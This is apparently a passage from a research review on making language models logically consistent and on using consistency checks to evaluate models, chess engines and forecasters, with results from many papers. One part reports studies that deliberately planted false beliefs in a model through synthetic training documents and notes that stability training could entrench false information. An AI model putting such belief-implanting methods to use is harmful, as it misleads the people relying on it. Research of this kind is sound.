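Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and other entities. They used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. For the unsupervised version, they asked the model for ten factual claims at a time and used its answers as seeds. For the supervised version, they drew 20 labelled claims from CREAK's training set and used the true ones as seeds.

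| Source of seeds | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No training, only examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
| The model | Seeds only | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
| The model | Seeds and generated statements, without the selection step | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| The model | Seeds and generated statements, with the selection step | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
| Labelled claims | Labelled claims only | 77.2% ± 5.4 |
| Labelled claims | Labelled claims and generated statements | 80.6% ± 3.1 |
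| Both | Both sets of statements | 84.9% ± 0.9 |

Without trusted seeds, accuracy rose by 12 points. About 70% of that gain came from training on the seeds alone, without using any logical relations. Some of it may reflect the model learning the task, since even randomly labelled examples closed much of a similar gap in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments. A run with randomly labelled seeds would help settle this, but Akyürek and colleagues don't report one.

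Adding the generated statements raised accuracy by another 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. The evidence that the selection step helps is stronger. Without it, the same number of generated statements gave accuracy six points lower, no better than training on the seeds alone.

With trusted seeds, the generated statements added 3.4 points, near the low end of the 3 to 26 points that Akyürek and colleagues report for supervised use. The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. The supervised version scored below the unsupervised one, but it had only about 60 training statements while the unsupervised version had 586, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of trusted seeds. Adding the trusted data to the model's own data raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

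The model's own seeds may work so well partly because most of them are true, since a model asked for facts tends to generate well-known ones. Akyürek and colleagues prove that if a seed's answer is correct with probability at least p*, training helps on a related question when a correct seed multiplies the model's probability of the right answer by more than 1/p*. With p* = 0.8, for example, a correct seed would have to raise that probability from 40% to more than 50%. If a misconception made most of the related seeds wrong, so that p* was 0.2, the probability would have to rise more than fivefold. The proof covers a simplified version without the selection step, so it explains how correct labels can spread from mostly correct seeds, but not how consistency corrects wrong seeds.

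### More consistent but no more accurate

CREAK also includes 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as the claims that the actress Zendaya was raised in the United States and that she was raised in Scotland. Akyürek and colleagues report every column below except "both called false", which can be calculated from the others.

| Training data (unsupervised) | Both right | Both called true | Both called false | Accuracy |
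|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 34.4% | 18.4% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 47.6% | 20.4% | 28.8% | 72.2% |
| Contradictions | 47.6% | 12.0% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| Implications and contradictions | 49.6% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 73.0% |

Compared with training on seeds alone, training on contradictions greatly reduced how often the model called both claims in a pair true. Accuracy didn't improve, because the model instead called both claims false more often, which breaks no logical rule.

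In another experiment, the model could see the test claims but not their labels. Training it on related claims it wrote for each test claim gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions lowered this to 80.3%, while adding only those that passed the double-check raised it to 85.5%. These figures varied by half a point or less between runs, so they are clearer evidence than the main results that bad links lower accuracy. Applying the selection step to each test claim without training gave 77.7%, six points above ordinary prompting.

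### Teaching a model new facts

Akyürek and colleagues used MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that depend on changed facts, to test whether a model can take in new information. If the United Kingdom has a new prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister's wife?" changes too. With ten changed facts, fine-tuning on the facts alone gave 0.7% accuracy, the best earlier method, which looks facts up in an external memory, gave 15.3%, and deductive closure training gave 41.7%. With 1,000 changed facts, deductive closure training reached 15.4% at best, against 11.4% for the earlier method.

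The changed facts in this part of MQuAKE are invented, so the 26-point gain measures how well the method spreads false statements. It would presumably spread true ones just as well. One of the invented facts associates the American basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a Finnish ball game. From the game's popularity in Finland, the model inferred that Billups was born there, which is false and doesn't follow from the seed.

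Akyürek and colleagues also tested the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model trained on "A's mother is B" to fail when asked for B's child. Their method raised accuracy on the reversed questions from 2.2% to 48.3%, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. Accuracy at reversing descriptions, such as "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", rose much less, from about 3% to between 11% and 16%.

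### Later work on training with consequences

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, also generated consequences but did not select them for consistency. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on short passages and then asked it questions about them without showing the passages. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy, barely above the untrained model's 32.7%. Adding the model's own list of implications raised accuracy to 39.7%, and using implications written by GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%.

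They then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen for writing the implications that led to the most correct answers, and accuracy reached 47.0%. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reuses the same prompt and also trains on a passage together with its implications. Both methods treat the passage as true, so they would spread a false passage's claims in the same way.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true and described its background and implications. After training on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model applied the wrong temperature to related tasks. The model still treated most of the false claims as true when told to scrutinise them, and when a second model spent four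 turns pointing out contradictions.

Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied it in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A model's other knowledge therefore partly protects against an absurd seed, but less so against a plausible one, such as a common misconception.

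Errors can also spread when nobody asks the model for consequences. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that after an update, some correct answers about connected facts became wrong, as far as five links away. Spreading new knowledge to its intended consequences is harder, and *PropMEND* (2025) describes existing methods for doing so as largely lacking.

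### How many generated consequences are wrong

Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 of the implications and contradictions generated from trusted CREAK seeds and found 74 valid. The model's double-check kept 33 of the 100, of which 27 were valid. This raised the valid share from 74% to 82%, but it removed 47 valid ones along with 20 invalid ones.

The error rate depends on whether an implication must follow strictly from the seed or only be plausible given it. For MQuAKE, only 30% of the generated implications met the strict standard, while 78% met the looser one. When the model first recalled related facts, the figures were 36% and 69%. An invalid implication can still happen to be true, so these figures don't measure the share of wrong labels, but they do show that implications generated from a trusted seed aren't always reliable. The method probably benefits from stopping after one step,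 since errors accumulate along a chain of implications.

More capable models make fewer mistakes. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, gave four models tables with 15 rows and asked for inferences such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". Programs written by language models checked each inference against the table. Llama 3.1 8B's inferences were correct 48.7% of the time, compared with at least 90% for two open models from OpenAI. Llama's inferences almost never mentioned anything outside the table, so its errors were in what it claimed about the data. For the larger OpenAI model, human annotators agreed with the checking program 97.5% of the time. Reading a table is a narrower task than deriving the consequences of a fact about the world, so these rates may not apply there.

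### Earlier systems that repaired answers with a solver

Before researchers trained models on generated consequences, they used logical relations to correct a model's answers after it had given them. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model called Macaw about 85 animals and plants, and collected rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A solver then changed answers to minimise the total weight of broken rules and overruled answers. This is a weighted version of choosing the nearest consistent labelling.

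The repairs raised the F1 score from 69% to 86%. F1 is high only if a model accepts most of the true statements and few of the false ones. Macaw had accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules about mutually exclusive categories exposed many of these errors. For example, Macaw labelled a pine both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with the pine being a tree.

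The solver also made new mistakes. For example, Macaw correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" false, but the solver reversed that label because several weak rules about tails and catching mice together outweighed it.

The improvement in F1 is hard to interpret because of how Kassner and colleagues made the test labels. People labelled the statements at the start of each chain of implications, and Kassner and colleagues used the rules to derive the rest. A system that follows the same kind of rules will match those labels even where a rule has an exception.

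Kassner and colleagues also tried anchors on a small scale. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the wrong answers so far, about six on average. The final F1 rose by two points, not counting the corrected answers.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that removes the need to write rules by hand. ConCoRD uses a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and passes these judgements to a solver. On the BeliefBank questions, it raised Macaw's F1 from 0.83 to 0.91, while the dataset's own rules raised it only to 0.86. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly applying fixed rules.

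The solver could also take a trusted sentence and treat it as true. When asked for Australia's first capital, one model favoured Canberra. Adding a sentence that said Melbourne was the initial capital led the solver to choose Melbourne. Across a larger set of questions the gains were small, partly because the right answer wasn't always among the candidates.

### Building the rules into training

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, put the rules into the training loss, so the model needs no solver when it answers. For each rule, the loss is

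L = −ln(probability that the model's labels satisfy the rule),

where the model's probabilities for the individual statements are treated as independent. Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and let a and b be the model's probabilities that the daffodil is a flower and that it is mortal. The only forbidden case is a flower that isn't mortal, so L = −ln[1 − a(1 − b)]. If the training data also record that a daffodil is a flower, both statements must be true, and L = −ln(ab).

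| Probability of "flower" (a) | Probability of "mortal" (b) | Loss from the rule alone | Loss from the rule and the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 3.51 |

With the rule alone, the model can reduce the loss as much by denying that a daffodil is a flower as by accepting that it is mortal. Adding the recorded fact that a daffodil is a flower makes the denial increase the loss. If the recorded fact were false, the same formula would still push the model towards accepting what that statement implies.

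In the main experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on facts about only seven entities. They used the 796 facts that could serve as premises, with rules linking them to other statements. They then tested the model on 12,636 BeliefBank facts about 85 entities. Consistency in the table is the share of applicable implications that the model's answers satisfy.

| Training data | Method | F1 | Consistency |
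|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None | ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Premise facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Premise facts | Fine-tuning with rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5% of all facts | Fine-tuning with rules | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10% of all facts | Fine-tuning with rules | 0.89 | 0.93 |

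Fine-tuning with rules on the premise facts raised both accuracy and consistency on facts the model hadn't seen. The contrast with ordinary fine-tuning is less informative than it looks, because about 90% of the facts are false and that method taught the model to call nearly everything false. When trained on a random 10% of all the facts, roughly 107 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than fine-tuning with rules. With 5%, the rules raised consistency from 0.83 to 0.92 but left F1 at the original model's 0.81. The test labels also come largely from BeliefBank's rules, so F1 is not an independent check on whether following those rules leads to the truth.

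The two measures diverged more clearly in experiments with Llama-2-7B. Training on negation alone raised negation consistency, the share of statements that got the opposite label from their negation, from 34% to 48%, but lowered F1 from 0.27 to 0.22. Training on facts and implications raised F1 to 0.98 but lowered negation consistency to 1%. Combining all the constraints gave an F1 of 0.75 and negation consistency of 82%. Making the model consistent in one respect therefore didn't make it consistent in others, and didn't always make it more accurate.

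Calanzone and colleagues also trained Llama on properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72. The original model reached 0.47 when given examples in its prompt. However, they tested only properties that the narrower category shares with the broad one, so the test couldn't detect whether a model had learned to ignore exceptions, such as by inferring that penguins fly because birds do.

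The method assumes that its rules are correct, as Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used the same kind of loss with rules written by language models. One rule, so strict that it allowed only 2% of the valid labellings, lowered consistency by 0.23 and F1 by 0.05. Rules that were too permissive did much less harm, and some still improved consistency. Leaving out a doubtful relation is probably safer than including it.

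### Allowing "unknown" as an answer

Deductive closure training has to label every statement true or false, including statements generated from a seed it has rejected, even though that seed no longer constrains them. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) enforce consistency on problems where "unknown" is also a possible answer. Given some premises, a hypothesis is true if it follows from them, false if its negation follows, and unknown if neither does. Negating the hypothesis swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged.

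Their method asks a model about the hypothesis and its negation separately:

- If one answer is true and the other false, it accepts them.
- If either answer is unknown, it asks again, with instructions to use "unknown" only when a necessary premise is missing. If just one answer is still unknown, the other decides the result.
- If both are still unknown, it asks whether each statement follows, yes or no. It chooses true or false only if exactly one does.
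- If both are true or both are false, the model chooses between the two consistent results.

On 204 problems written in formal logic, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so these scores understate what they can do. The method used between four and five calls per problem, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with using the same number of calls for repeated attempts.

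Before the follow-up questions, both models answered "unknown" too often. Checking negation consistency can't detect this, because a model that answers "unknown" to everything is consistent. The follow-up questions corrected some of these answers, but they also led Claude to answer true or false more often when the premises didn't settle the answer. It made this mistake on 21 of the 69 problems whose correct answer was "unknown", up from 13. GPT-5.2 made it on eight, the same number as before.

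## Consistency checks on chess engines, forecasts and factual answers

Deductive closure training and the solver-based systems before it used logical relations to change a model's answers. A more modest use is to show that some answers must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for questions whose answers people can't grade, either because the model is better at the task than they are or because nobody knows the answer yet.

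Each check combines a relation P between questions with a relation Q that must hold between their true answers whenever P holds. A model f passes if its answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) satisfy Q whenever the questions x₁, …, xₙ satisfy P. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives a team a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. Here P is "the first event requires the second", and Q is "the second probability is at least as high as the first".

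Anyone can verify a violation of this rule without knowing anything about the team. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing the check proves much less, since the complete misconception about Australia's capital also satisfied every relation.

### Chess engines

Chess engines judge positions far better than people do, but even a beginner can tell that some pairs of positions must have the same value. Fluri and colleagues ran four consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used 400,000 positions from a database of games for three of the checks. For the fourth, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where the orientation of the board doesn't affect the value.

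| Change that should not affect the rating | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but 0.6% of 200,000 positions is about 1,200. The engine's rating assumes that both players choose their best moves, so playing its recommended move should leave the rating almost unchanged. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after its own recommended move it gave Black no chance. The move had exposed Black to checkmate, so the first rating was wrong. The inconsistency showed that there was an error, but finding it took further analysis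 of the game.

Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for inconsistent positions, and it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. A random sample can therefore understate how often someone looking for a model's worst errors would find them.

Leela still beats any human player. A violation proves an error about particular positions and says little about how good the engine is overall.

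### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

Fluri and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about future events. These models are now old, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The last column shows GPT-4's results when they prompted it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Check | What counted as a failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the prompt |
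|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The two probabilities miss a total of 100% by more than 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get probabilities more than 20 points apart | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Order over time | Forecasts of, say, a sprint record often move in an impossible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | Two ways of calculating the chance that both events happen differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

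The rows use different thresholds, so the high rates for Bayes' rule don't show that it was the hardest check. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the paraphrase failures.

The prompt made GPT-4 more consistent about negation, the relation it targeted, but slightly less consistent about paraphrases. The rise for Bayes' rule was only five cases out of 51. Fluri and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't generally improve the others.

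The bail experiment used real criminal records from the United States. The right decision is hard to establish, partly because nobody can observe what a jailed suspect would have done if released. But a longer or more serious record shouldn't help a suspect get bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but changed its decision when the record was worse.

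This failure rate is much lower than the rate for the forecasts. Fluri and colleagues attribute it to the small number of facts in each record, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. A model could pass this check every time with a bad rule, such as denying bail to everybody.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

The failure thresholds in these experiments were somewhat arbitrary, and a 20-point gap in one check isn't comparable with a 4-point gap in another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced the thresholds with a common unit, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

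The forecaster's probabilities can be treated as the opening prices of a hypothetical market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. The trader therefore gains by moving the price towards the outcome and loses by moving it away.

Suppose the forecaster gives an event a probability a = 0.7 and its negation b = 0.5, a total of 120%. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. The total profit is

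- 2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if the event happens, and
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if it doesn't.

The guaranteed profit is highest when these are equal, which requires

p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)].

Substituting this value of p into either line gives the measure of inconsistency,

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

In the example, p is 0.604 and V is 0.043.

| Price the trader moves | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
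|---|---|---|
| Event, from 0.700 to 0.604 | −0.147 | +0.277 |
| Negation, from 0.500 to 0.396 | +0.190 | −0.234 |
| Total | +0.043 | +0.043 |

V is zero when the probabilities a and b add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, roughly the value for probabilities of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near certainty. Probabilities of 99% and 11% also add up to 110%, but their V is 0.057.

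The trader's new prices are also a repaired forecast, and they have a better total score than the original pair whether or not the event happens. But if the event happens, lowering its probability from 0.7 to 0.604 makes that forecast worse, and the improvement in the total comes entirely from the forecast for the negation.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from eight language models from 2024 and gave them 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

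A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with smaller violations were more accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass, which follows from the rules themselves.

| Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
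| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
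| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The two rules about the chance of several events happening together correlated most strongly with accuracy. A forecaster can't satisfy these rules by always answering 50%, because half of 50% is 25%. That may be why they track accuracy better than the negation rule, whose correlation was positive for one set of questions and negative for the other.

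Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall correlation arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency measure correlated only slightly more strongly, but a second measure, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, reached 0.85 and 0.66.

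More recent models show a similar pattern. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for 14 probabilities about a stock's return on the next trading day, each in a separate session. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of 78.33%. The profit a bettor could guarantee from such inconsistencies varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores, which measure accuracy, varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked in nearly the same order on consistency and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some models may have seen the stock prices in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

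The wording and grouping of questions greatly affect consistency. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15, an irrelevant remark about a phone battery at 70% increased inconsistency, while asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed almost all of it. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes reliably. But asking for related answers together is a weaker test, because the model can adjust each answer to fit the others, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that any of them is right.

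### Whether repairing forecasts makes them more accurate

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two forecasts about an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. This correction improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong.

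Even then, the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.040 to 0.025. For rules of this kind, a mixture of two consistent sets of probabilities is also consistent. By a standard result in geometry, moving to the nearest consistent set therefore never takes us further from any other consistent set. If the rules are correct, the real outcomes form a consistent set, so the move can't increase the total squared error.

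This guarantee is compatible with the capital example, where a single negation pair corrected nothing on average, because probabilities can fall partway between true and false. If someone labels both a statement and its negation true, the nearest consistent probabilities are 50% and 50%. The total squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, although we know no more about which statement is true. As with labels, the repair changes nothing if the forecasts are already consistent.

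Paleka and colleagues tested repair with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their program generated related questions, asked the model for their probabilities too, and replaced all the probabilities with the trader's consistent prices. It then repeated the process on the repaired forecasts. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

| Rule enforced | Negation checks failed | Average violation over all ten rules | Brier score |
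|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Weighted average (the tenth rule above) | 53% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation rule made the forecasts follow that rule better, but it also made them less accurate and more likely to break other rules. Failures of the "and" rule rose from 20% to 65%. Enforcing paraphrase consistency or the weighted-average rule improved accuracy slightly. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing these rules didn't reliably help.

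The harm probably arises because the Brier score covers only the original questions, while the guarantee covers the original and its negation together. If a model forecasts negated questions less well, adjusting both forecasts equally to make them consistent makes the original ones worse. Yuan and colleagues' data support this explanation for a later model. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and a worse 0.176 on their negations. Its probabilities for an event and its negation typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, so inconsistency persisted in late 2025.

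Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions. In their main method, a smaller model takes the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each, and produces new forecasts. They trained the smaller model on the outcomes of earlier questions, with a penalty for inconsistent forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and "exactly one outcome" rules |
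|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten attempts at the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Reconciler without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Reconciler without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Reconciler given ten attempts at one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

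The first two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one of them made them less accurate. The trained reconciler improved both consistency and accuracy, but most of its gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from the logical relations between questions. Removing the inconsistency penalty, or replacing the related questions with repeated attempts at one question, made no clear difference to the Brier score, while removing the reasoning made a large difference. The related questions and the penalty mainly improved consistency, and the accuracy came from the reasoning and from training on real outcomes, which are true labels.

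Training the reconciler for accuracy alone also made it much more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a similar result from 2025. Chandak and colleagues trained a forecaster on outcomes, and its consistency violations fell even though the training didn't target them. So consistency and accuracy may be correlated largely because accurate forecasts are consistent. If so, making inaccurate forecasts consistent probably wouldn't bring the same benefit.

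### Stable answers and true answers

Researchers have used related questions and altered contexts to estimate how stable a model's factual answers are. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Repeating a question was therefore a poor way to measure how easily the model's answer would change.

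They proposed a score based on about eight related questions for each fact. If the fact is who held a post in a mathematical organisation, the related questions might concern that person's career. The score is

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same frequencies for the related questions. A model that always gets the main fact right but scores 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on four related questions has an S of about 0.55.

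Xu and colleagues compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, in four models. The models had answered nearly all of them perfectly beforehand. When other agents gave misleading answers or hints, accuracy fell to 81–88% on the high-scoring facts and 71–77% on the low-scoring ones. The models therefore tended to resist pressure better on facts when they also knew related facts.

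S measures how stable a true belief is. Calculating it requires the correct answers, and the test covered only facts the models already knew, so the results can't show that a well-connected belief is more likely to be true. Without the correct answers, one could measure only whether a model's answers fit together, and a consistent misconception would also score well.

Training can also make a model's answers more stable. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it hadn't known, then trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Its accuracy under pressure averaged 61%, compared with 33% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The second step only preserves the answers the model has learned, so it would also preserve false ones. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make false information resistant to correction.

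In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether stability can indicate truth when the correct answers are unknown. They put a related but uninformative sentence before each question and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. In Fluri and colleagues' terms, P is that both prompts ask the same question, and Q is that the answers match.

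The table shows how well this measure separated correct from incorrect answers, averaged over 16 models. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The comparison method, self-consistency, measures how often a model repeats its answer when the prompt stays the same.

| Task | Stability across contexts (AUROC) | Self-consistency (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Facts in longer texts | 0.873 | 0.858 |
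| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

Stable answers were more likely to be correct on every task, so here stability is evidence of truth. This evidence was weakest for school statistics, where Wu and colleagues found many questions that models answered consistently but wrongly. They suggest that such answers reflect misconceptions shared across models. An unrelated sentence can change a guessed answer, but it provides no evidence against a misconception.

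### How much a pass is worth

Even a thorough set of consistency checks cannot establish that a model's probabilities are accurate. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bettor can make no guaranteed profit against a set of probabilities if and only if some probability distribution produces all of them. A test that looks for every such profit therefore finds every inconsistency, as Andrews points out. But a model can pass with any distribution, even one that puts nearly all the probability on Sydney being Australia's capital.

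Passing a consistency check is stronger evidence that a group of answers is correct when the check catches more errors. Suppose 20% of groups contain an error. If the check catches half of these groups, a group that passes still has an 11% chance (0.10/0.90) of containing an error. If most errors come from shared false beliefs and the check catches only one in ten of these groups, the chance is 18% (0.18/0.98). In both cases, a group that fails is certain to contain an error, provided the rule behind the check is correct.

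Training a model to pass the check can reduce the share of errors it catches. If the model learns to make its wrong answers agree, the check catches almost no errors, and the chance of an error after a pass stays close to 20%. The correlations between consistency and accuracy came from models not trained to pass these checks, so they may not hold for models that were. Paleka and colleagues give the same warning about using their measure as a training target.

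Checks left out of training may still be useful. When Paleka and colleagues enforced negation, the model failed negation checks less often even though its forecasts became less accurate. Its average violation over all ten rules rose, so an evaluator who had held back the other nine would have had a warning before any of the forecast events took place.
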